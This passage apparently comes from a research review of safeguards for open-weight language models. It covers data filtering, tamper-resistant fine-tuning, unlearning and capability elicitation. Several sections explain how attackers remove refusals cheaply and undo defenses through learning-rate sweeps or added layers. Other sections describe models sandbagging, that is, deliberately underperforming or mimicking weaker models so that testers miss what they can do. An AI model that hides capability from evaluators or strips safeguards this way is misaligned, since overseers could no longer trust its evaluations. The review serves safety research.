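The trend with size could also reverse. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few documents a filter misses. Suppose a fact appears in 1,000 documents and the filter catches 98% of them. The model still trains on the other 20, which may be enough for it to start learning the fact. If the dataset grows tenfold and the fact appears in 10,000 documents, the same filter misses 200. A filter may therefore have to catch a larger share of the relevant documents as datasets grow, even if models don't learn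 any faster.

Rathi and Radford randomly changed some of the labels the filter relied on and found that, even in small models, a few extra errors made filtering much less effective. They could partly make up for a poor classifier by removing more text, but this somewhat weakened the model's other abilities.

### Looking up the missing facts

A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien's filtered models did well on 1,000 questions about biology papers when the prompt included the relevant abstracts. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, because it disrupted the model's use of biology text wherever the text came from.

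But no combination of defenses withstood both fine-tuning and a helpful passage in the prompt. The fine-tuning presumably undid the circuit breaking, and the passage supplied the information the filter had removed.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model adds little if someone can find the right passage with a search tool, because they could read it themselves. This is convincing for questions that a single abstract answers, but less so when the model can find and combine dozens of papers that its user would not understand. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defenses, but advises developers not to rely on it alone because of this weakness.

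The biology test also measures dangerous ability only indirectly. It tests knowledge of facts, most of which are fairly harmless by themselves, but not the ability to plan an experiment or work out why one failed. A model that fails the test probably lacks much of the relevant knowledge, but it might still help with parts of a dangerous project that depend on general scientific skill, which the filter leaves intact.

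### What filtering can and cannot prevent

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes from the research so far that filtering training data works best for whole fields of science or engineering. Filtering has not produced durable safeguards for narrower scientific topics or against simpler tendencies, such as toxic language or a willingness to comply with harmful requests.

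The difference between a field of science and a tendency makes sense because a model has to learn much more for the field. A field contains thousands of separate facts, many of which appear in few documents outside it, so a filter can remove them and an attacker has to teach them one by one. An insulting tone requires no special facts, so a model that knows ordinary language can pick it up from a few examples, whether or not its pretraining data contained much abuse. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered for harmful content, and found that they were not consistently harder to fine-tune into bad behavior than unfiltered ones.

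Two studies that O'Brien and colleagues discuss found that models trained without harmful text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful behavior, perhaps because a model needs to recognize such behavior to avoid it. This seems to be less of a problem for factual subjects. After Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, the token-filtered model refused them twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing ordinary requests noticeably more often. It may only have had to tell familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones. The document-filtered model, however, refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

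Narrow topics may be hard to protect because they can contain so few facts. If a topic consists of 200 facts and each takes 2,000 tokens to teach, an attacker could teach a model all of them with 400,000 tokens. A model that knows the rest of the field may also work out some of the facts itself. Casper and colleagues list this kind of inference as an open problem, because language models can sometimes piece together knowledge that no single training document states.

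Teaching a model false information about the subject doesn't seem to help either. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the biology papers with errors, then added these versions to the training data of filtered models. Fine-tuning may have become slightly slower on one test, but the false papers often raised the models' biology scores. The researchers suspect that even incorrect papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

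Cybersecurity is particularly hard to filter because defenders need to understand the same weaknesses that attackers exploit. Filtering out text about breaking into computers would also remove much of what a model needs to protect them, and general programming text would still teach many of the underlying skills. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit harmful abilities of this kind without also removing beneficial ones.

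## Training models to resist fine-tuning

Filtering has to happen before pretraining. A developer with a finished model can instead try to make it tamper-resistant, so that its safeguards are harder to remove. The dangerous ability may still be in the weights, but recovering it should take more data, training steps or computing power.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, count a safeguard as successful if it still works after many kinds of strong attack and the model keeps its ordinary abilities. The second condition matters because overwriting the weights with noise would also stop an attacker. They assume the attacker can do only a limited amount of fine-tuning, such as 500 steps, because someone who could pay for a large fraction of pretraining could train an unprotected model instead.

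### Practicing against simulated attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues' method, TAR, starts with a model that has an ordinary safeguard. The developer repeatedly simulates an attack by fine-tuning a copy of the model on harmful data, then adjusts the original so that the same attack would achieve less. If θ is the original's weights and attack(θ) the copy's weights after the attack, training minimizes

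a × (safety loss at attack(θ)) + b × (ordinary loss at θ),

where the safety loss is low if the attacked copy is still safe, and a and b set the balance between safety and ordinary ability. Calculating exactly how each original weight affects the attacked copy would be too expensive. TAR therefore treats the attack as a fixed shift, finds the adjustment that would make the copy safer, and applies it to the original.

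Tamirisa and colleagues tried an obvious safety loss, which rewards the model for making harmful text as hard as possible for the attacked copy to predict. The attacker's loss rose sharply for the first few steps and then fell again, so the defense only delayed the attack. Training the copy to be as uncertain as possible about the next token eventually blocked the whole simulated attack. They tested TAR against up to 26 real attacks and report that it withstood hundreds of steps.

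TAR simulates a new attack for every adjustment to the model, so training against long attacks takes a lot of compute. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which simulates 300 steps of attack and reuses the resulting shift for 1,000 adjustments before simulating another. Training with PATCHER took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training.

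The researchers then attacked a PATCHER-trained Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights for 2,000 steps. It gave harmful answers to 18.2% of requests in one test, compared with 56.0% for a model with ordinary safety training and 91.2% for one trained with TAR. The attack used little data, though. Its dataset had 1,000 examples, only 200 of them harmful, and at four examples per step the model saw each one about eight times. PATCHER was much less effective when the harmful examples came from a different collection than the one used in its training. With one such collection, the model gave harmful answers to 71.4% of requests, compared with 76.1% for ordinary safety training. PATCHER was also less effective against larger attack datasets.

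### Scrambling harmful content

Other defenses change how the model represents harmful text. RepNoise trains the model so that its internal activity on such text resembles random noise, which should leave less harmful information for an attacker to recover by fine-tuning. The unlearning method RMU works similarly.

In *Antidote*, Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights for 20 passes over 5,000 examples, a fifth of them harmful. The model gave harmful answers to 77.9% of requests with the RepNoise defense and 79.4% without it. RepNoise and three other defenses became less effective when the researchers raised the learning rate or trained for more passes.

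### Slowing the optimizer

A third approach makes training inefficient. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how a developer could do this by increasing the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply its slope changes as the weights change.

In the simplest case, gradient descent becomes unstable if the learning rate exceeds 2/L, where L is the highest curvature in any direction. Suppose L is 10,000, but the change an attacker wants lies in a direction with a curvature of 1. The learning rate must stay below 0.0002. At 0.0001, each step covers 0.01% of the remaining distance, so it takes about 23,000 steps to cover 90% of the original distance. If the curvature were 1 in every direction, a learning rate of 0.5 would cover that much in four steps.

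Rosati and colleagues' method, SpecDef, raises the curvature without changing what the model does. It greatly enlarges some of the numbers in a layer and adds another layer that shrinks the result back. For example, multiplying by 10,000 and then by 0.0001 is the same as multiplying by 1. But if training adds 0.0001 to the second number, the output doubles. Adding the same amount to a single weight of 1 would change the output by only 0.01%.

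In Llama-3.1-8B, SpecDef changed scores on ordinary tests by at most one percentage point. With a multiplier of 10,000, attempts to restore unlearned biology knowledge ruined the model within about ten steps at every learning rate tested. The researchers count this as a success because the attacker wants a working model. Reliably preventing training on harmful requests took a multiplier of a million. Too small a multiplier can help an attacker. With a multiplier of 1,000, the model reached the target level of harmfulness in an average of 33 steps at the lowest learning rate, compared with 293 without SpecDef, although at least one of the three runs damaged the model.

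SpecDef's main drawback is that it interferes with all fine-tuning, including the harmless kind that is a major reason for releasing weights.

### How long the defenses last

According to Casper and colleagues, developers of defenses against fine-tuning often report that their models resist training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but when other researchers run the attacks, the best defense lasts only several hundred fine-tuning steps. One reason is that a defense that looks strong at one learning rate can fail at another.

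Rosati and colleagues tested ten earlier methods by fine-tuning each protected model at several learning rates until it scored above 60% on WMDP's biology questions. They stopped after 510 steps if it hadn't. Rosati also led the work on RepNoise, so one of the ten was his own. These are average step counts for three of the methods and for an unprotected Llama-3.1-8B:

| Defense | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
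|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| RMU | Over 510 | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | Over 510 | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | Over 510 | 126 | 66 | 66 |

TAR looks effective at the lowest learning rate, where the model's score rose only from 29.0% to 30.7% in 510 steps. At ten times that rate, the score passed 60% after 66 steps. At the three higher rates in the table, the attack took roughly three to seven times as many steps with TAR as on the unprotected model, partly because the unprotected model started higher, at 48.2%. All ten methods failed at one or more of the learning rates.

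One of the ten was O'Brien's pretraining filter, which had resisted 305 million tokens but failed here after 126 steps at the highest rate. The filtered model ended at 61.8%, well above the roughly 53% that O'Brien's unfiltered model scored on the original questions without fine-tuning. Such short training probably taught the model more about answering this kind of question than about biology.

Hossain and colleagues ran a broader comparison on refusals, trying up to 40 combinations of settings for each attack. They first tested five protected versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had published. TAR lowered the worst StrongREJECT score from 0.88 to 0.76, the largest improvement of the five. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, the harder version of MMLU, while the original scored about 45%. Of that loss, 8 points came from trouble following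 the answer format and the rest from wrong answers.

They then applied seven defenses to three models, using the settings recommended by each defense's developers. Two of the defenses reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, about what guessing would give with up to ten options per question. Attacks still raised these models' average harmfulness to at least 0.70. On two of the three models, four other defenses left average harmfulness after attack within 0.04 of the undefended model's.

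The defenses did better against a weak attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. Booster, a method that simulates a single step of attack, lowered the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 after Hossain and colleagues tuned its settings. Against the full-strength attack, harmfulness still ended at 0.82 or higher with every tuned defense. Booster might therefore protect a developer whose training data accidentally contain a few harmful examples, but not stop someone trying to remove the safeguard.

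### What the convergence result proves

Better tuning might improve some of these results, but Rosati and colleagues also prove a limit on the approach of slowing convergence. Under fairly standard assumptions about the network and its data, a developer can raise the curvature without limit while preserving the model's outputs only by increasing the largest singular values of the weight matrices, which measure how much each matrix can stretch its input.

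An attacker can undo this by spreading the stretching over more layers. If the largest singular value in a network of n layers is M, adding at most (k − 1) × n layers is enough to reduce it to

M^(1/k).

If the multiplier M is a million, splitting each layer into three reduces the largest value to 100. If the developer increases M to a trillion, the attacker needs six layers for each original one to get the same reduction to 100, so squaring the multiplier only doubles the size of the attacker's model.

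The experiments followed this pattern. When the researchers protected a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B, one extra layer overcame a multiplier of 100,000, two overcame a million and three overcame a billion. When they protected every layer of a model with 360 million weights, overcoming a multiplier of 10 million raised memory use from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. These increases are a small burden for anyone who can already fine-tune a large model.

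The proof covers defenses that work by slowing convergence, which Rosati and colleagues consider a broad class, but it doesn't show that every form of tamper resistance must fail. It also addresses only the speed of training. An attacker who restores fast convergence still needs documents on any subject the model never learned.

### When the provider runs the training

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model without giving them its weights. The customer uploads data, and the provider trains and runs the model on its own computers. The provider can then choose the learning rate, add its own safety examples or repair the model afterward, which it can't do once it releases the weights.

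SAFEHOLD, a defense from Tian and colleagues, adds two terms to the customer's training objective:

customer's loss + 0.6 × (change in the first token) + 1.0 × (loss on a full refusal).

The provider calculates both extra terms on eight of its own harmful requests. The first term keeps the model's predictions for the start of an answer close to the original model's. The second trains the model to complete a standard refusal, because fine-tuned models often start one and then comply.

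The SAFEHOLD defense was tested on five models trained for 600 steps on 300 harmful examples. Without a defense, the models complied with an average of 95.1% of harmful requests across three coding tests. With SAFEHOLD the average was 23.1%, lower than the original models' 52.0%, although individual results ranged from 6% to 45%. The best of five competing defenses averaged 47.4%. A version of SAFEHOLD that supervised only the first word of the refusal, instead of the full refusal, averaged 61.7%. Longer training on the harmful data reduced the protected models' compliance, from 36.3% after 300 steps to 23.1% after 600, presumably because every step also included practice at refusing.

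The side effects look small but are hard to interpret. The protected models refused 2.7% of harmless requests and solved 48.4% of ordinary programming problems, up from 42.0% for the original models. But the unprotected fine-tuned models reportedly refused 59% of harmless requests while complying with nearly all harmful ones, which is strange and raises doubts about what the test of harmless requests measured.

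A provider can also repair a model after fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues' method, Antidote, sets to zero the weights that matter most for producing harmful answers. In their main test, it lowered the rate of harmful answers from 79.4% to 64.6%, but also reduced accuracy on the customer's task by about two percentage points.

None of these measures protects downloaded weights, because an attacker who runs the training can leave out SAFEHOLD's extra terms, skip the repair and choose any learning rate. Only a defense built into the weights before release still applies, so SAFEHOLD's results are weak evidence of whether an open-weight model would resist the same 300 examples.

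### Whether raising the cost is enough

A safeguard doesn't have to last forever to be useful, since needing skill and money to remove it might stop most people from doing so. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) acknowledges that durable safeguards could raise attackers' costs, but warns against relying too heavily on the current ones.

So far, the added cost of fine-tuning is small. Going from 20 steps to 66 more than triples the number of steps, but 66 is still very few. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Searching for settings that work adds to the cost, but if each attempt cost $10, trying 40 combinations would cost $400.

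Attackers can also share the models they fine-tune. Thousands of open-weight language models fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards already exist. If one skilled person removes a safeguard and uploads the new weights, everyone else can skip the work. A safeguard's strength therefore depends on how much work the most capable person willing to share would need to remove it, which may be far less than a typical attacker would need. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that some attackers may not need to change the weights at all, because they can manipulate the model's prompts or internal activity with less effort.

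The argument is more convincing when safeguards are removed by accident. A company that fine-tunes a model for customer service isn't searching for the learning rate that best removes its refusals, so a modest defense could prevent harm. Rosati and colleagues similarly distinguish safety without an adversary from security against one. They expect that even a defense that takes a substantial training budget to break would deter only attackers with little skill or money, not a government determined to develop weapons.

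A defense's strength also depends on whether it makes the attacker use more compute or more data. TAR mostly forces an attacker to train for more steps on the same examples, and extra steps take little compute. Needing more data could be a bigger obstacle when the attacker wants specialized knowledge, but Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of one.

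## What a failed fine-tuning attempt shows

A failed fine-tuning attempt doesn't set a lower limit on how much data a model needs. If training on 50 examples fails, the smallest number that works could still be 50 or fewer, because a different 50 examples, or the same ones with a different learning rate, might have worked. If training on 50 examples succeeds, the smallest number is at most 50, but that upper limit can be far too high. O'Brien and colleagues note that some earlier researchers trained for much longer than it took to defeat a safeguard.

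In an exercise that Taylor and colleagues ran, testers wrongly concluded that a model called Oak was hiding nothing, because training it didn't improve its score on a set of cybersecurity challenges. Oak underperformed only on those challenges. The testers had 80 person-hours for tests that involved training, and ran out of time before they could train models on tasks that use software tools, so they trained Oak on demonstrations from two other tests. Later tests showed that one demonstration of the right task would have been enough to raise its score.

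### One model, many results

*Distance Is Not Enough* shows how much the settings matter. The researchers made a Llama 3.2 model with a billion weights unlearn facts about some of TOFU's invented authors, then tried 18 ways of restoring them. They measured extraction strength, the share of an answer the model can complete word for word after seeing the beginning. A model that needs the first six words of a ten-word answer scores 0.4.

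These are some of the results for a version unlearned with RMU and a comparison model that was never trained on the facts. AdamW, Adagrad and plain gradient descent are optimizers, the rules for adjusting the weights based on the loss.

| Optimizer | Learning rate | Training data | Passes | RMU model | Never taught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | – | – | – | 0.035 | 0.060 |
| AdamW | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Forgotten and retained | 1 | 0.047 | 0.062 |
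| AdamW | 10⁻⁵ | Forgotten and retained | 1 | 0.461 | 0.068 |
| AdamW | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Forgotten and retained | 1 | 0.611 | 0.103 |
| AdamW | 10⁻⁴ | Forgotten and retained | 1 | 0.134 | 0.109 |
| Adagrad | 10⁻⁴ | Forgotten and retained | 1 | 0.597 | 0.083 |
| Plain gradient descent | 10⁻⁴ | Forgotten and retained | 1 | 0.035 | 0.059 |
| AdamW | 10⁻⁵ | Forgotten only | 1 | 0.038 | 0.066 |
| AdamW | 10⁻⁵ | Retained only | 1 | 0.039 | 0.059 |
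| AdamW | 10⁻⁵ | Forgotten and retained | 10 | 0.999 | 0.365 |

A tester who used AdamW at only the lowest learning rate would have thought the unlearning was robust, but doubling that rate brought back much of the forgotten text. At the highest rate, the training damaged the model, and its score for knowledge it was supposed to keep fell from 0.581 to 0.445.

Plain gradient descent recovered nothing from any of the unlearned models, but the researchers tried it at only one learning rate. Unlike AdamW and Adagrad, it doesn't rescale the adjustment to each weight, so it often needs a much higher rate. It probably failed because its steps were too small.

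Training on only the forgotten examples or only the retained ones brought back almost nothing, but training on both together worked well. The run on forgotten examples lasted only about 50 steps, which may be part of the reason it failed. But the same kind of run raised the score of another RMU version of the same model from 0.056 to 0.420, so a result from one model may not hold for another, even one made with the same method.

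Only 8 of the 18 attempts recovered a meaningful amount of the lost capability in any unlearned model. The paper disregards the other ten, on the grounds that a setting where nothing comes back "says nothing about robustness". This seems right, and a study that reported only one of those ten could not have known that its result was uninformative.

### Which weights unlearning changed

Earlier work by Siddiqui and colleagues had linked an unlearned model's resistance to how far unlearning moved its weights. The main finding of *Distance Is Not Enough* is that which weights moved matters more. When a model trains on a text, each weight changes in proportion to the activity of the input it multiplies. If that input is active on the forgotten text but inactive on all other text, training on other text doesn't change the weight, so the change made by unlearning remains.

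The researchers turn this into a score,

FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D),

where D lists the squared change in each weight, F and R list how important each weight is for the forgotten and the retained text, and cos measures how closely two lists line up. Across 30 unlearned models, the rank correlation between this score and the amount recovered was −0.78, compared with −0.36 for distance. (A perfect predictor would get −1.) Leaving out the researchers' own unlearning method, which sets chosen weights to zero, changed these figures to −0.74 and −0.10.

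The score takes 25 seconds to calculate for the small model, compared with about half an hour for the shortest attack, but it can't replace the attack. The researchers concede that it mainly separates methods that change a few chosen weights from methods that change nearly all of them slightly, and that it ranks the latter poorly. The explanation behind the score also weakens once the attacker has the forgotten text, because that text reactivates the silent inputs.

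The distance a model's weights move can be a misleading sign of how well unlearning worked. Adding random noise to a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion weights moved them almost as far as the researchers' own method did, but only lowered the model's score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 58.3% to 56.2%. Retraining then failed to raise the score, but this isn't evidence of robust unlearning, because the noise had removed almost none of the capability in the first place.

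### Training for longer

The attacker also chooses how long to train. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) applied six defenses to four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights, then fine-tuned each protected model on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes at each of three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. Every run made the model more harmful, raising its StrongREJECT score by an average of 0.372. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six protected models finished with scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the unprotected model.

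In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass, over the same stretch of training as in the unprotected model, so many of the defenses did little to delay it. The exception was the model Zephyr with a defense called VAA, whose harmfulness never rose above 0.069. That model was also less capable from the start, scoring 42.5% on general questions compared with 66.4% for the unprotected version. The training also lasted only three passes, and more might have succeeded.

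Zloczower and colleagues recommend plotting success against the number of steps and checking that doubling the steps doesn't increase it. Carlini and colleagues proposed this check in 2019 for attacks on other machine-learning systems. Few real attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000. If the curve is still rising, the tester stopped too early. A flat curve is less conclusive, because some models trained with reinforcement learning make no visible progress for a long time and then improve abruptly.

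Less obvious choices can matter as much. In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues described TAR as the first method to be robust under their evaluation. Other researchers later overturned the early conclusions about TAR and RepNoise by changing details such as the random seed, training software, prompt template or data.

### Controls that make a failure informative

A failure becomes better evidence as the tester rules out other explanations for it.

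| Control | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Same attempt on the original model | Crediting the safeguard with a limit or side effect of the training |
| Same attempt on a model whose ability is known to return | Mistaking a weak attempt for a strong safeguard |
| Same attempt on a model that never had the knowledge | Mistaking new learning for recovery |
| Testing on held-out facts | Counting answers that the training data supplied |
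| A sweep of settings, data and run lengths | Mistaking one bad choice for a general limit |
| General tests before and after | Mistaking a broken model for a safe one |

For refusals, the original model can serve as both of the first two controls. If ten harmful examples don't make an ordinary chat model comply, they can't test a protected one. For unlearning, the original model already knows the facts, so retraining it can reveal damage and set a ceiling for the recovery rate, but can't show whether the attempt is strong enough to bring back suppressed knowledge. To check that, the tester needs a second unlearned model that is known to relearn easily, such as the RMU version in the table of settings. Plain gradient descent failed on that model too, so that attempt was too weak.

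The model that was never taught the facts shows what score to expect if the unlearning worked. After one pass of training, the model unlearned with the researchers' own method had an extraction strength of 0.120, compared with 0.068 for the never-taught model, so some knowledge had probably survived. After ten passes the scores were 0.752 and 0.365, so by then the training was clearly teaching the facts as well as recovering them.

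A tester looking for deliberate underperformance needs a similar comparison with a model that hides nothing. In the exercise by Taylor and colleagues, one honest model gained 10 percentage points on science questions after a single demonstration, and the testers continued to suspect it of hiding ability. The weaker model they used as a reference gained as much on another test. So whether a model gains 10 points is poor evidence of whether it is hiding ability.

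General tests matter most when harmfulness falls during an attack. In one of Zloczower's runs, a protected Qwen3 model reached a harmfulness of 0.363 and then dropped to 0.241. Someone watching only that number might think the defense had recovered, but the model's score on general questions had fallen from 45.5% to 25.5%. It was losing the ability to answer anything well. (This would still count as a success for a defense meant to ruin the model under attack.)

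### When elicitation puts a limit on risk

Developers usually want to conclude from a failed attempt that a model won't do better in real use than it did in their tests. Redwood Research sets out what has to be true for that conclusion to hold.

Outsiders may get more out of a model than its developer did. The developer can address this risk by using a test team at least as skilled and well funded as the likely attackers. This works while the situation stays the same, but no team can match several years of progress by everyone who does AI research. If the developer keeps the weights secure, it can repeat the test as methods improve and respond to worrying results. Once it has released the weights, it can still repeat the test but can't take the model back.

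The other worry is that the model itself performs worse in tests than it would in use. Redwood Research gives one argument for addressing this by prompting and another for addressing it by fine-tuning on the task.

The argument for prompting starts with a helpful-only model. The developer lists the reasons the model might underperform, such as an aversion to harm, a habit of imitating what a human would say, or deliberate sandbagging. Helpful-only training should remove any of these that appear during it. A general aversion to harm would probably appear if the training included some dangerous tasks. Sandbagging on only a few important tasks might not, so the developer has to argue separately that it is unlikely.

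That last step has become harder to defend. Redwood Research thought the models of the time were probably not capable of such targeted sandbagging, and suggested checking their scores for suspicious patterns, such as failing easy questions while passing hard ones. But Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that leading models can recognize tests and adjust their performance to resemble a weaker model. In their exercise, testers examined transcripts and tried different prompts but failed to detect models trained to copy a real weaker model's answers. Nobody has shown that models would learn to do this without researchers training them to, but normal-looking scores are now weak evidence that a model isn't sandbagging.

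The argument for fine-tuning doesn't need sandbagging to be unlikely. It needs three other things to hold:

1. If the model underperforms on the test tasks, it also does so on the training tasks.
2. Underperforming earns a higher loss or a lower reward.
3. Training removes whatever it penalizes in this way.

Oak is a counterexample to the first, since it didn't underperform on the tasks the testers trained it on. Choosing the training tasks at random helps only if there are enough of them. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five chosen at random and tests it on the other five. If the model holds back on just one task, there is a 50% chance that it was never trained on that task directly.

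The third condition has the best experimental support. Redwood Research expects few examples to be enough because "don't underperform" is a simple rule, like "don't refuse", and the results from password-locked models mostly support this. But training is imprecise and may never correct rare underperformance. If a model underperforms on one task in 1,000 and this adds 2 bits of loss each time, the average loss rises by only 0.002 bits. A model might also recognize its own writing. It could then learn to predict a good demonstration written by someone else and still do badly when it writes the answer itself. Redwood suggests splicing human-written passages into the model's answers at irregular points, so that it can't tell whose words come next.

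### Abilities nobody can demonstrate

The second condition fails when the model can perform better than the demonstrations it is trained on, as password-locked models could when researchers trained them on weak demonstrations. Reinforcement learning has the same problem if graders can't recognize the best answers.

The model may be better than people in only some respects, such as knowing far more about an obscure subject or working in a way that suits it but not them. Redwood Research mentions that AI agents on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did. Training such an agent to work like a human could make it perform worse.

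Extra effort can make up for some of this, since a person can spend a week demonstrating something an AI agent does in five minutes. Developers can also use a stronger model, as Taylor and colleagues did with Claude Opus, but the developer of the strongest model has no stronger one to use. The remaining option is to let the model try many times and reward its successes. This can work if the model sometimes succeeds and a program can check the result, as in much of mathematics and programming.

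Experiments with password-locked models can't settle how serious this problem is, because they use the model's score with the password as a ceiling, and no such score exists for an ability that nobody has observed. Elicitation therefore gives the best support for a limit on risk when people can demonstrate a task well or programs can check it. The support is much weaker for other abilities, including some that worry developers most, such as hiding messages in ordinary text.

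### Fine-tuning in dangerous-capability tests in 2026

Two government assessments from July 2026 mostly tested open-weight models as released. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which was made by the Chinese developer Z.ai and was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) states that CAISI tested no version with the model's own safeguards removed. It calls the refusal results a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model, because they cover only prompting.

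Refusals probably had little effect on GLM-5.2's cybersecurity scores, since it refused none of ten tasks that involved developing software exploits. But a model that doesn't refuse can still perform below its best. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics tests when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai had supplied, and fine-tuning can change a model's performance much more than a prompt can.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that two open-weight models it tested, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months. AISI made no specific effort at elicitation and thinks it therefore underestimated the open models slightly. That may be right, but only a comparison with fine-tuned versions could show that the underestimate is slight. If it is larger, defenders have less time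 to prepare than the estimate suggests.

A model's failure may reveal little about its cause. In AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 kept up with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI points out that a model that stalls like this could lack the cybersecurity skill for the next step or be unable to sustain a long plan. Fine-tuning GLM-5.2 on long tasks from other fields might help to tell which.

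There is less public evidence about developers. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) concluded that public disclosures gave no sign that developers of open-weight models were thoroughly testing what their models could do with the safeguards removed. Meta has since reported testing its Muse Spark model before and after adding safeguards. Testing beforehand shows what the model does without them, but not what further training could add. OpenAI went further in 2025 by fine-tuning its open-weight gpt-oss models to be as dangerous as it could make them (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

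## How developers test for the worst case before releasing weights

Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested the larger one on long-form questions about creating a biological threat. The version with safety training scored 0% because it refused to answer. A copy that OpenAI had fine-tuned to stop refusing and to be better at biology scored above the company's estimate of about 20% for human experts.

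OpenAI's paper *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* points out that developers of earlier open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused harmful requests, although a determined attacker would use a modified version. Anyone with the weights can remove the refusals. In worst-case fine-tuning, the developer makes such modifications before release and measures the result.

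Few developers have published such tests. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten of the most downloaded language model families released in 2025, and gpt-oss was the only one with tests of this kind. (Other developers may have run some without reporting them.)

### The attacker OpenAI assumed

The worst case depends on who does the fine-tuning. OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker who understands machine learning, has good reinforcement learning infrastructure, can collect specialist data and can spend seven figures in dollars on computing. This attacker cannot train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, so they have a reason to start from its weights.

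Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers vague, which makes their tests hard to compare. Zhang proposes describing attackers by their technical skill, subject knowledge, organization, infrastructure, money and time. OpenAI's description is fairly specific about skill and money but sets no time limit.

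A model reaches OpenAI's threshold for "High" risk in biology if it gives novices meaningful help with creating known threats. A novice could not have done this fine-tuning, and the researchers note that even assembling some of the data probably took more expertise than a novice has. But a novice can download a model that someone else has modified and shared, so it makes sense for developers to assume a skilled attacker when they release weights.

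The first of the attacker's two aims is to remove refusals. OpenAI did this by using reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its ability on general benchmarks. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, puts the cost of removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3, Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2, at about $1,200.

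The second aim is to raise the model's ability in a dangerous field. For biology, OpenAI trained gpt-oss on tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

### Results in biology and cybersecurity

In biology, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one of OpenAI's four benchmarks and lower on the other three. In tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, although OpenAI had trained it specifically for that task.

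OpenAI's researchers compared gpt-oss with o3 because the company had already judged o3 to be below the High threshold. If gpt-oss did no better than o3 even after fine-tuning, it was probably below the threshold too. They also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models to see what its release would add. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the best of them at biology, but on most tests another model came close. The researchers concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability, and this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

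The comparison was uneven because OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model. The others would probably have improved with similar training, so the results may exaggerate gpt-oss's lead. That would have made OpenAI's release decision more cautious. But the comparison also didn't show how dangerous the other models could become with fine-tuning, even though people could already download them.

Fine-tuning improved cybersecurity performance much less. The score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss stayed below o3. OpenAI did not compare it with other open-weight models in this field. In simulated networks, where an attack takes several linked steps, none of the models succeeded without hints. Training on demonstrations and picking the best of several proposed actions added at most four percentage points.

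The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges. That many tries may be practical for someone searching public code for weaknesses, but an attacker on a live network would risk being discovered.

OpenAI's researchers attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding web browsing. Neither could help much with cybersecurity, because the original model had never refused those tasks and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. The model's most common mistakes were general ones, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early.

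OpenAI therefore mostly measured what the model could already do but refused to, plus the benefit of being able to look things up. The study is much weaker evidence about how much a larger or better dataset could improve the model. The cybersecurity training used only 264 challenges, none involving previously unknown weaknesses in real software, and the researchers list the limited size and variety of their data among the study's shortcomings.

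### Halving the biology data

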